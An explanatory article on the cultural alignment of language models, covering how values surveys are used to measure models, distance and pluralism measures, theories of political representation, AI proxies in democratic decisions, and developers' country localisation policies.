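# Cultural alignment of language models: what it means for a model to represent the values of a population

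## Measuring a population's values and asking a model the same questions

Cultural alignment is the degree to which a language model's behaviour reflects what a given population commonly considers desirable and proper. This definition closely follows the one in *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). In most studies, the population is the adult residents of one country. Cultural alignment matters because people all over the world consult models made by a small number of companies, about family and religion as well as practical tasks.

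A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. In pre-training, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts well across an enormous body of writing. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as example answers or people's ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions and behaves as the developer wants. Either stage could tilt a model towards some people's values. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) mention both the mix of training text and the people who give feedback as possible sources of the Western leaning they measured.

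Researchers have mostly measured such a leaning with methods borrowed from social science. They ask a model questions that survey organisations have already asked people in many countries, then see whose answers the model's answers resemble.

### How the surveys collect their answers

Researchers most often use the World Values Survey, an academic project that has questioned people in waves since the early 1980s. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. In each country, a team draws a random sample meant to represent all adults, with an effective sample size of 1,200, or 1,000 where the population is under two million. The effective size allows for the precision lost when many people in a sample come from the same few places. Interviewers mostly visit respondents at home and record the answers on paper or a computer, according to WVS Indonesia, the survey's Indonesian branch. But in New Zealand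 the team posted questionnaires to people on the electoral roll, and people may well answer a question about abortion differently on a form than in front of a visitor.

A sister project, the European Values Study, shares many of the questions. The two projects' joint file for 2017–2022 covers more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* page. The Integrated Values Surveys combine the long-run files of both projects, which go back to 1981.

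The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks more about politics and current affairs. Its spring 2026 global survey mixed telephone, face-to-face and online interviews. In Canada a year earlier, Pew Research Center (2025) reached 1,024 adults by telephone, with a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points. Pew then weighted the answers by gender, age, education, region and each person's chance of selection. Weighting corrects for groups that are over- or under-represented in the sample. If a group makes up 10% of adults but 15% of respondents, each member's answers get a weight of two-thirds.

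The analyst calculates the national result for a question by adding up the weights of the respondents who chose each answer option and dividing by the total weight. This gives the response distribution, the weighted share of respondents who chose each option. Many studies of language models take these distributions from GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that pools questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. Khan and colleagues used 180 of its questions, those with four ordered options and complete data for 15 countries.

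### From distributions to dimensions and maps

A few hundred distributions are hard to take in, so two older research traditions compress them.

The Values Survey Module grew out of the first study by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. That study covered 116,000 IBM employees in 40 countries, according to *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022). The questionnaire now has 24 questions with five answer options each, and four questions measure each of its six dimensions. The descriptions in the table follow *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (Gerlach and Eriksson, 2021).

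| Dimension | What a high score stands for | One of the four questions behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Less powerful people accept and expect an unequal distribution of power | How often are subordinates afraid to contradict their boss? |
| Individualism | People look after themselves and their immediate families only | How important is time for personal or home life? |
| Masculinity | A preference for achievement, assertiveness and material rewards | How important are chances for promotion? |
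| Uncertainty avoidance | Discomfort with uncertain and ambiguous situations | Should an employee never break an organisation's rules? |
| Long-term orientation | Thrift and education as preparation for the future | How important is doing a service to a friend? (High importance lowers the score) |
| Indulgence | Free satisfaction of the drive to enjoy life | How important is keeping time free for fun? |

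The scoring works on national averages. For individualism, let m01 be a country's mean answer on the importance of time for personal life, m04 on job security, m06 on interesting work and m09 on having a job that family and friends respect. On all four, 1 means "of utmost importance" and 5 means "of very little or no importance". Then

individualism = 35 × (m04 − m01) + 35 × (m09 − m06) + C

so the score rises when people care more about free time and interesting work than about security and respect. The multiplier matters a good deal once the respondent is a machine. Among a thousand people, one person's change of mind barely moves the mean. If a model gives one fixed answer per question and that answer slips by a single step, the score moves by 35 points. The gap between Saudi Arabia and the United States on this dimension is 66 points in the published scores that Asseri and Asseri (2026),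 in *Calibrated to Whom?*, use as their benchmark.

C is a constant that each researcher chooses, and nobody has published the constants behind the official country scores, so the absolute distance between a model's score and a country's is undetermined. Khan and colleagues set all the constants to zero. Asseri and Asseri compare the scores of the same model answering as a Saudi and as an American, and subtracting one score from the other cancels the constant. This is closer to the questionnaire's intended use. The *Values Survey Module* page of Geert Hofstede BV, which owns the copyright, restricts the questionnaire to comparing samples from two or more societies that match in everything but culture, and rules out scoring an individual or a single country. A model answering as itself has no age or occupation to match with those of human respondents.

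The other tradition produced the Inglehart-Welzel map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. It places each country on two axes. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion, authority and the family, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance of diversity. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) also lists a high degree of individual autonomy in planning one's life among the self-expression values.

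Ten items from the Integrated Values Surveys determine a country's position on the published map. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) lists them: happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, and two indices. One index compares support for order and stable prices with support for participation and free speech as national goals, and the other concerns the qualities children should learn. The analyst takes each country's mean on each item and standardises it so that every item has the same spread across countries. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the ten items on which countries differ most, and a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.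 Finally, the analyst rescales and shifts both sums to fit the map (x = 1.81 × the first component + 0.38, and y = 1.61 × the second − 0.01).

Researchers place a model on the map by applying the same weights to its ten answers. Tao and colleagues then measure the straight-line distance from the model to each country. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The weights come entirely from differences among countries, so they may not suit differences among models. Because the map reduces ten numbers to two, quite different sets of answers can also produce the same position.

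Both methods also discard disagreement within a country. Suppose that on a question with options numbered 1 to 4, half of one country's population picks 1 and half picks 4, while another country's population splits evenly between 2 and 3. Both countries have a mean of 2.5, so they look the same in Hofstede's scores and on the map.

### Putting the questions to a model

A questionnaire written for people needs some adapting before a model can answer it, and researchers adapt it in different ways.

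The most common format is multiple choice, in which the prompt contains the question, the options and an instruction to reply with only one of them. Khan and colleagues contrast this with free-form assessment, in which the model answers in its own words and the researcher interprets the text. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) uses a method between the two. The researchers told models what the ends of each scale meant, left the form of the reply open, and used a set of rules to convert it into a number. They checked 127 of the wordier replies by hand and found that the rules were right 97.6% of the time. Refusals were a bigger problem. The ten models declined to answer between 0.8% and 20.8% of the time, and to keep the comparison fair, the researchers dropped eight questions that not every model had answered. Most of these were about controversial topics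 or particular institutions, so the comparison lost some of the questions on which populations are likely to differ.

A researcher also has to decide what counts as the model's response distribution. Before it writes anything, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The researcher can take the probabilities of the option labels, rescale them to add up to one, and treat them as shares, or let the model answer in full many times, with some randomness, and count the answers. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, did both for most of their models, but could only count full answers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, whose interface gave them no usable probabilities. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) recommends dozens of samples per question. Other studies use a single answer, either by setting the randomness to zero or by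 asking twenty times and keeping the most frequent reply, as Wightman and colleagues did. Asseri and Asseri questioned an unusual model, JEV, in English and Arabic. It returns a probability for each option and never writes text.

These spreads differ in meaning from a national distribution. If 30% of Canadians choose an option, that share of the population holds the view, or at least reports it, whereas a model's 30% is how often a single model chooses that option.

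Prompts also differ in what they reveal about who is supposed to be answering. When a prompt names no country, person or role, researchers get the model's default answer. In practice, the line between a default answer and one given in a role is blurry. Tao and colleagues measured what they call the default with the instruction "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", and with nine rewordings such as "typical person" and "world citizen". These instructions name no nation, but they already assign a role of a kind. Wightman and colleagues gave no such instruction.

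A second option is to change the language, for example by asking in Korean to get answers that reflect Korean values. This cannot isolate one country's values in Arabic, English or Spanish, which people speak in many countries with different values. The third is a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person from a given country or group. Tao and colleagues told each model that it was an average human being born and living in the country in question. Asseri and Asseri added age and gender, describing, for instance, a young woman from Saudi Arabia and a young American woman.

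A study that questions a Saudi persona in Arabic changes both the language and the persona, which makes their effects easy to confuse. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, separated them by asking ten models 63 questions from Hofstede's module and the World Values Survey in 11 languages, with and without an explicit cultural perspective.

### How far apart are two sets of answers?

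The researcher then needs to quantify the gap between the population's response distribution and the model's. For options that have an order, from "very important" to "not at all important", a natural choice is the normalised earth mover's distance, which da Silva and colleagues use. The name comes from picturing one distribution as heaps of earth and working out how much earth someone would have to carry, and how many options along, to turn it into the other.

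The calculation uses cumulative shares. For K ordered options, let P₁ be the share of the population on the first option, P₂ the share on the first or second, and so on, and let Q₁, Q₂ and the rest be the same for the model. Then

distance = ( |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |P₍K−1₎ − Q₍K−1₎| ) ÷ (K − 1)

The last option contributes nothing because both cumulative shares equal 1 there. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when one distribution is entirely on the first option and the other is entirely on the last.

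In a hypothetical population, 10% of people choose the first answer to a question, 30% the second, 40% the third and 20% the fourth. One model always gives the third answer, the most common one, and another picks among the four uniformly at random.

| | Option 1 | Options 1–2 | Options 1–3 | Distance from the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | |
| Always the third option | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0.10 + 0.40 + 0.20) ÷ 3 = 0.233 |
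| Uniformly random | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | (0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) ÷ 3 = 0.10 |

The random model is more than twice as close, even though its answers express no view on the question and the other model gives the most popular answer. Random answers can therefore look closer to a population than a definite view does. The population's own members do no better. Someone who always picks the first option is 0.567 away, and the average distance over all members is 0.327.

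The formula is working as intended, because it measures whether a set of answers could pass for a sample of the population, and no single opinion can. But we can learn little from a low distance until we know what random answering would have scored on the same question.

A different measure can reverse the order. Wightman and colleagues compare the model's most frequent answer with each respondent's answer, divide the gap by the number of options, subtract the result from 1, and average over respondents. In the example, the model that always picks the third option gets 0.825. The random model gets about 0.71 on average, because its most frequent answer is determined by chance. Which model is closer to the population therefore depends on whether the measure compares the overall distribution of answers or the model's answer with each respondent's.

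### What the human figures can bear

The surveys are also less of a fixed yardstick than a table of distances makes them look.

The most obvious difficulty with the survey data is their age. Tao and colleagues used each country's latest data from 2005–2022, so one map can combine answers from the 2000s with answers from the pandemic. New data are coming slowly. The eighth wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024. The University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page lists it as planned for 2024–2026, but the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, in *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, expects it to be completed by the end of 2028. Hofstede's scores are older still, and many come from the original IBM study. Geert Hofstede BV defends rarely updating them by saying they are "like climate data, not like share prices". A meta-analysis cited by Gerlach and Eriksson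 gives this some support. It found that later studies largely reproduced Hofstede's differences between countries, but that the match weakened over time.

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn use the country as their unit of analysis, which they call "a gross simplification" that is still useful for a broad view. Survey researchers disagree about how much this simplification leaves out. In the summary by Wightman and colleagues, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) hold that two people from the same country can easily differ more in their values than the averages of two countries do, whereas Akaliyski and colleagues (2021) defend nations as units around which people organise their values, more so than around demographic groups or world religions.

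The most awkward doubt is whether a question works the same way in every country, as comparisons between countries assume. Survey methodologists call this property measurement invariance. Its weakest form, configural invariance, requires that the same items indicate the same underlying value in each country. Metric invariance also requires that they indicate it equally strongly. Comparing national averages further requires scalar invariance, which means that people who hold a value to the same degree give the same answer on average, whatever their country. Translation and habits of answering can both undermine this. If people in one country think it boastful to call themselves "very happy", the country's mean will be lower even if people there are just as happy.

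Wightman and colleagues cite Alemán and Woods (2016), who found that the World Values Survey's value orientations lacked configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. The problem is therefore worst for the countries from which models appear most distant. If an item measures something different in Jordan than in Sweden, a model's distances from the two countries are not comparable, even if the model answers consistently. Invariance results were better for the short value questionnaire in the European Social Survey, which is one reason to prefer it, though it covers only Europe and Israel.

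## What it can mean for a model to represent a population

Suppose that the survey behind a comparison is sound and that a model's answers come out close to those of Canadians. It would be natural to say that the model represents Canadians, but the word "represent" covers at least five claims:

- The model's default answer is the one a typical member of the population would give.
- The model's answers, over many attempts, have the same distribution as the population's.
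- On request, the model can portray members of the population or predict their answers.
- The model's replies give each reasonable view a place.
- The model speaks for the population, with authority from it.

Evidence that a model represents a population in one of these senses is often not evidence that it does so in another. Whether a model should represent a population in any of these senses is a separate question.

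The claim about a typical member is the loosest, because a divided population may hardly have one. If 60% of people say yes to each of ten questions, and their answers to different questions are independent, only 0.6% of people say yes to all ten. The figure would be higher in real surveys, where answers to related questions are correlated, but a model that always sides with the majority may still give a set of answers that very few people share.

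### Three definitions of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the claims about distribution, portrayal and reasonable views, and proposes them as ways one system could serve people who disagree.

A model has distributional pluralism with respect to a population if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each response as the population is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

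P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y an answer and g the chosen group of people. P_M is the model's probability of giving the answer, and P_H is the share of the group that gives it.

Sorensen and colleagues describe several limits. Somebody has to choose the population, and for a general product such as ChatGPT it is unclear who that should be. For many open-ended requests, nobody has data on how often people would give each response. The model must also express harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless the developer first restricts it to reasonable answers. In a setting such as customer support, a developer may not want answers to vary at random.

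A good overall match can also hide serious errors, as two examples from Wu and Bodhwani show. In the first, 70% of people choose one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third, while a model gives these answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. Only a tenth of the model's answers are misplaced, but it never gives the third answer. In the second, a population consists of two equally large groups, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps these two figures still matches the overall average of 50%, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

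Steerable pluralism concerns how a model responds when it is told to adopt an attribute, such as a value, a school of thought or membership of a group. The researcher lists the attributes the model should be able to adopt. The model is steerably pluralistic if its answer to a question is consistent with, or follows from, whichever of these attributes it is given. Someone must decide which attributes are acceptable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad ones invite stereotypes.

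They also point out that faithfulness is harder to define for a population than for a doctrine. An ethical theory may imply a single answer to a dilemma, whereas Brazilians will disagree about the answer. A model that has to answer "as a Brazilian" could give the majority's answer, pick an answer at random in proportion to how many Brazilians hold it, or describe the range of opinion. The definition does not specify which of these is faithful.

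Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. If W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to question x, the model is Overton-pluralistic when its output M(x) contains exactly that set:

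M(x) = W(x)

W(x) is hard to specify. Paying experts to judge millions of questions is expensive, and a carelessly drawn window creates false balance by placing a fringe view beside a well-supported one. The definition also only makes sense for replies long enough to contain several answers.

Wu and Bodhwani split the test into two scores, coverage and validity. Coverage is the share of the reasonable views that the reply includes, and validity is the share of the views in the reply that are reasonable. If there are three reasonable views and a reply sets out four views, including two of those three, its coverage is two-thirds and its validity is one-half. Without the validity score, a model could do well by listing every opinion it can generate.

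Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions. In research on Meta's Llama 2, a model from 2023, fine-tuning made the model less representative by one definition and more so by another. Sorensen and colleagues put multiple-choice survey questions to the smallest Llama 2 before and after fine-tuning. The distance between its answers and those of Americans rose from 0.43 to 0.56, on a measure where 0 means identical distributions. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 controversial questions to a model of the same size and let it answer freely, five times per question. Before fine-tuning, it mostly argued for yes or for no. Afterwards, it presented both sides much more often, and its five replies differed less. The format of the questions contributed to the contrast between the two studies, since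 a model that must pick one option cannot set out both sides.

### One question, four models

Take a question with no established correct answer, such as whether shops should open on Sundays, and a population in which 60% say yes and 40% say no. Four imaginary models respond to the question differently.

| Model | Gives the typical answer | Matches the distribution | Portrays or predicts members on request | Gives both views a place | Has authority to speak for people |
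|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | Yes | No | Unknown | No | No |
| Says yes six times in ten | Six times in ten | Yes | Unknown | Not in any one reply | No |
| Sets out both sides | No | No | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Says no, but correctly predicts 60% yes | No | No | Predicts; portrayal unknown | No | No |

With only two options, the earth mover's distance is the difference between the two shares of yes answers. The model that always says yes is 0.4 away from the population, and the one that says yes 60% of the time is at 0. Comparing the models with individual people again reverses the order, because the model that always says yes agrees with a randomly chosen member 60% of the time, and the matched model only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Someone who asks the matched model the question twice has a 48% chance of getting two different answers.

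A researcher can't measure a distance for the model that sets out both sides, because it never picks an option. The researcher would have to discard its reply as a refusal or force it to choose. Its reply would also be just as suitable for a population in which 60% said no. To remedy false balance, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. If the model did that with figures for this population, its reply would also include a prediction.

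The model that answers no is the furthest from the population, at 0.6, although it is the only one that has given accurate information about it. Wu and Bodhwani caution against treating a model's sampled answers as interchangeable with the percentages it reports. A correct percentage also doesn't establish that the model could answer convincingly as someone who favours Sunday opening. Establishing that requires a separate test of steerability.

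### Resembling people and acting for them

The last column of the table contains only "No" because authority does not come from a pattern of answers. Political theorists have long distinguished the two. The most influential treatment is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises. Pitkin calls representation descriptive when the representative resembles the people represented, and substantive when the representative acts on their behalf and in their interest. A parliament with the same proportion of farmers as the country is descriptively representative in that respect. A lawyer represents a client substantively and need not resemble the client.

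Comparing a model's default answers with survey responses measures how closely the model resembles a population. A model can also represent a population by portraying it, as a picture represents its subject. The philosopher Thomas Fossen distinguishes this sense of representation from acting for others. For example, a model that answers no to a survey question but correctly predicts that 60% of a population would answer yes portrays that population accurately without resembling it.

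If each model had to cast one vote on Sunday opening for the whole population, the model whose answers perfectly match the population's distribution would vote against the majority four times in ten. The model that answers no by default could vote yes every time by following its prediction of the majority's answer. The model that most closely resembles the population could therefore be worse at voting on its behalf.

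Following the majority is only one idea of what a representative should do. Delegates carry out the wishes people have expressed, while trustees use their own judgement, as the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke told his voters he would. Pitkin's account draws on both ideas, with representatives promoting people's interests while remaining responsive to their wishes. A survey figure of 60% records wishes, but a trustee would need more than that figure to judge whether Sunday opening would be good for the population.

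Authorisation and accountability add a relationship between the representative and the people. Authorisation is the process that gives a representative the standing to act for others, such as an election, an appointment or a lottery. Accountability can mean either that representatives explain what they have done and why, or that the people can punish them for doing badly, a distinction made by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge. A member of parliament who misreads her district still has the right to vote on its behalf, and the district can remove her. A model has no such right even if it matches the district perfectly, and the residents have no procedure for correcting or dismissing it if their opinions change.

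Conversely, proper authorisation does not make anyone a good representative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that authorisation provides no standard for judging how well a representative behaves.

A person can also represent a group that never elected or formally selected them. The philosopher Wendy Salkin calls such a person an informal representative when an audience treats them as speaking or acting for the group, for example by treating them as a credible source on what the group wants. A company does much the same with a model if it asks the model what Nigerians think of a product and relies on the reply. The model then influences how others see Nigerians, though Nigerians have given it no authority.

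### Models as citizens' proxies

People could, in principle, grant a model that authority themselves. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that would process each bill and vote according to its owner's preferences. Elections make people choose between bundles of policies, though someone may like one party's plans for taxes and another's for schools. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) suggests software agents could separate these bundles by estimating what each citizen thinks of each proposal.

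Gudiño-Rosero tested such estimates with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Six models, all from 2024 or earlier, were trained on some of the choices and then predicted others. Their predictions were better than those of a rule that assumed people always prefer the proposals of the candidate on their side of politics. This shows that the models had learned more than party loyalty, though the rule was a weak baseline because it used only one fact about each person.

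*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a good proxy by the outcome it leads to. The test case was a procedure in which three to five people in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question and a model drafted a consensus statement from them. A proxy is a good representative if the final outcomes are, on average, worth as much to the participants as those the owner's own contributions would have produced, even if the proxy's words differ from the owner's. This definition does not require the owner to have authorized the proxy, so one built without the owner's knowledge could satisfy it.

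Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object to proxies even on the assumption that they predict well. They judge them by six democratic values:

- equality, the equal standing of everyone who has a say;
- authorisation of those who hold power, together with their accountability;
- participation in political life as a good in itself;
- conciliation between people with opposed interests;
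- transformation of people's preferences through contact with others;
- collective intelligence, the better decisions that come from pooling what people know.

Lazar and Manuali grant that an agent might follow its owner's preferences more faithfully than a politician does, and that the experiment is worth running. But citizens who hand politics over to an agent no longer take part in it. The agent also works from the preferences it last collected. Consulting its owner more often would keep it up to date, but she would still miss the encounters with opponents that might have changed her mind. Lazar and Manuali also doubt that a set of agents would produce ideas as diverse as those of the citizens behind them, or the new proposals that people develop by taking an active part in public life.

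Their argument from conciliation is weaker. They argue that losers have reason to accept a majority vote because anyone can see how the result came about, whereas a language model's workings are opaque. This is a serious objection to letting one model write the decision. But if each proxy casts an ordinary vote, anyone can still inspect the count, and only the way each proxy reached its vote is opaque. Letting owners check and overrule their proxies would reduce that problem, but it would take up some of the time that proxies were supposed to save.

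In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people in the United States helped to divide budgets among AI safety priorities in three ways. Each person joined a discussion with AI agents, briefed an agent to speak for them in a discussion, and gave their views to a single model that wrote the policy alone. People's average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them and 6.1 when the single model wrote the policy.

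Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, and their judgements of its accuracy explained almost none of the gap between speaking and having an agent speak. This fits the view that taking part is valuable in itself, although Anthis and colleagues could not establish what did explain the gap. Their fairness results are more favourable to proxies, since participants rated the two procedures about equally fair, but the exercise had far less at stake than a national vote.

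Even if every agent represented its person accurately, some people could have more say than others. In another experiment, which ran 5,947 discussions between agents acting for simulated people, the final budget was closer to a person's wishes when that person's agent had instructions to write longer messages or to be less cooperative.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that people should use AI-generated pictures of public opinion as compasses that suggest possible directions, never as binding decisions, because no collective will exists independently of the procedure for finding it. An ordinary poll collects quick reactions to fixed options, while a deliberative poll asks people again after they have learned about the issue and discussed it, and the results can differ. On this view, the 60% support for Sunday opening is partly a product of how and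 when people were asked, so a model that predicts the figure perfectly has predicted the result of a particular polling procedure.

### What published studies leave unsaid

Researchers often do not specify which kind of representation they mean. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews 281 papers from 2022–2025 on making language models behave in socially desirable ways. All come from the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language technology. Annotators read each title and abstract and labelled the behaviour the paper aimed to produce. The most common label was "underspecified". From closer reading, Dönmez and Falenska conclude that papers rarely state precisely what they are aligning, and often leave unclear which population is relevant and why, or how far their claims extend beyond the data.

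The labels may exaggerate the problem, because an abstract leaves out much of a paper. Dönmez and Falenska also don't report how many papers fail to justify their choice of population. But they closely read all the papers in the groups on values, morals and culture, so their conclusion is better supported for cultural alignment than for topics where they read only a selection.

Wu and Bodhwani found a similar gap in a different collection, which runs to October 2026. Of 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics, only 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and a group of real people whose answers or judgements could be used to test it. Ten of these tested whether a model matched the distribution of answers in particular countries or regions, and seven tested whether it could be steered towards them. Four tested whether a model's replies covered the range of reasonable views, but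 each did so for a population as a whole, and none compared coverage between countries or regions.

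## The case for matching the population a model serves

Researchers who measure how far a model is from a country's values usually treat that distance as a defect. This assumes that a model should reflect the values of the people who use it, which is a moral claim that needs its own defence.

### One set of values in many societies

The most common argument is about scale. A foreign film or newspaper is one influence among many, but a handful of models now help people all over the world to write, study and make decisions, so a slight leaning in each reply could add up. Researchers call the feared outcome value homogenisation. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) says that models may consistently amplify some values and suppress others, which suits some users better than others. According to *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), the drift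 is towards the norms of English speakers, the Global North and the well-off, so societies would not necessarily converge on a midpoint between their values.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha tested whether AI suggestions make Indians' writing more like Americans' in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024). They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short English texts about their favourite food, public figure and festival, plus an email asking their boss for leave. Some participants wrote unaided, and others saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, which often proposed pizza as the food and Christmas as the festival. The average similarity between Indians' and Americans' texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

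The study compared the writing of people who had suggestions with that of people from the other country who had none. The suggestions moved Indians' writing towards Americans' unaided writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' towards Indians' by 0.12. Both effects are small, but the shift was larger for Indians, as the argument predicts.

Similar wording does not necessarily mean similar thinking. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) analysed code submitted to contests on the data-science site Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. The text of the code became more alike, but Burtch found no sign that the underlying approaches did. Contest code is very different from religion or family life, though, and in the writing experiment some of the content changed too. Indian participants who received suggestions shifted towards Western foods and described their own festivals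 more as an outsider would. The experiment did not test whether their values changed.

Even if homogenisation is real, matching is only one remedy. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, repeated some of these tasks with 149 Indians and Americans, and first showed some of them a chart of the AI's supposed values. Those who saw the chart took on average 20% less of their text from the AI. Most of the suggestions were neutral on the charted values, so simply reminding people that an AI can have values may have been enough. A developer could therefore reduce the AI's influence on people's writing without adapting it to any country.

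### Worse service, and no standing to overrule a public

A second argument for matching is that a model with unfamiliar values is a worse product. Evidence from the writing experiment is mixed. The model's suggestions cut the time per task by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted, and they edited suggestions in slightly more of their tasks. They saved as much time as Americans by taking more of their text from the model (53%, compared with 42% for Americans).

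*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study by researchers at Meta, provides better evidence. The researchers recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four replies to each. For most requests, one reply leaned towards one end of an axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map, one leaned towards the other end, one was balanced, and the fourth was the ordinary reply of a Meta model. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models, whose replies in English fell almost exclusively on the secular and self-expression side, a range that covered only 41% of the participants' preferences.

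The models also fit Americans poorly, because Americans' preferences were far more varied than the models' replies. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. This supports the complaint that models serve many people badly, but distance from the developer's country is only part of the reason.

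The third argument is about who is entitled to choose a model's values. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, hold that a model trained on a vast body of text has already absorbed many conflicting moral traditions. They argue that alignment gradually removes these and leaves "the idiosyncratic values of the aligners", so the aligners owe everyone an argument for the values they chose. OpenAI concedes part of this in *Collective alignment* (2025), which begins by stating that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

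A defender of matching can also argue that a company's staff have no mandate to overrule the public of another country on questions such as abortion or the place of religion in schools. Some values have to shape the model's default answer, and the people who live with the consequences have a better claim to supply them than the staff do. This argument does not give the model authority to speak for those people.

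### Country, group or person

"The people who use it" could mean a whole country, a group within it or an individual user. Countries are convenient because they have surveys, laws and governments to negotiate with, but people may not define their own culture by nationality. In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, a Google survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) asked respondents which three identities mattered most when they thought about culture. Religion or tradition came first with 48%, ahead of family (39%), nationality (36%) and ethnicity or tribe (34%). In Nigeria, 70% chose ethnicity or tribe and only 27% chose nationality. A model matched to "Nigerians" would apparently be matched to an identity that most of these respondents left out of their top three, though all of them were under 35 and older Nigerians might answer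 differently.

The homogenisation argument also applies within countries. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI suggestions made Indians' texts more similar to one another, and Americans' texts too. If every country had its own model with a single default, the countries might stay distinct while people within each one became more alike. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) mathematically models writers who repeatedly use an AI that may in turn learn from their writing. Depending on how the AI adapts, either all the writers converge on one norm or each settles into a style of their own. In this mathematical model, personalisation can therefore preserve differences.

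Matching the individual fits less well with the argument about standing, which concerns a public's right to settle its own rules. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) discusses one compromise, proposed by Kirk and colleagues and called "personalisation within bounds", in which users adjust the model to their liking as long as they do not break the community's rules. The proposal leaves open which community sets the rules.

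### How developers adapt models to countries

Developers have mostly adapted models to countries. For example, OpenAI launched its OpenAI for Countries programme in May 2025, promising "AI of, by and for the needs of each particular country", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025).

OpenAI set out its policy on local adaptation in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026). Local versions run on the company's global model, but should use local languages and accents, respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". A pilot version for students in Estonia incorporates the national curriculum and local teaching methods. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, limits this adaptation. No local version may enable persecution or mass surveillance, or undermine participation in civic life. In ChatGPT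 itself, localisation may change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the reply must state what kind of information is missing and why.

These rules cover facts in much more detail than values. For example, the policy does not specify whether an Estonian and an Indian version could give different advice about adult children living with their ageing parents.

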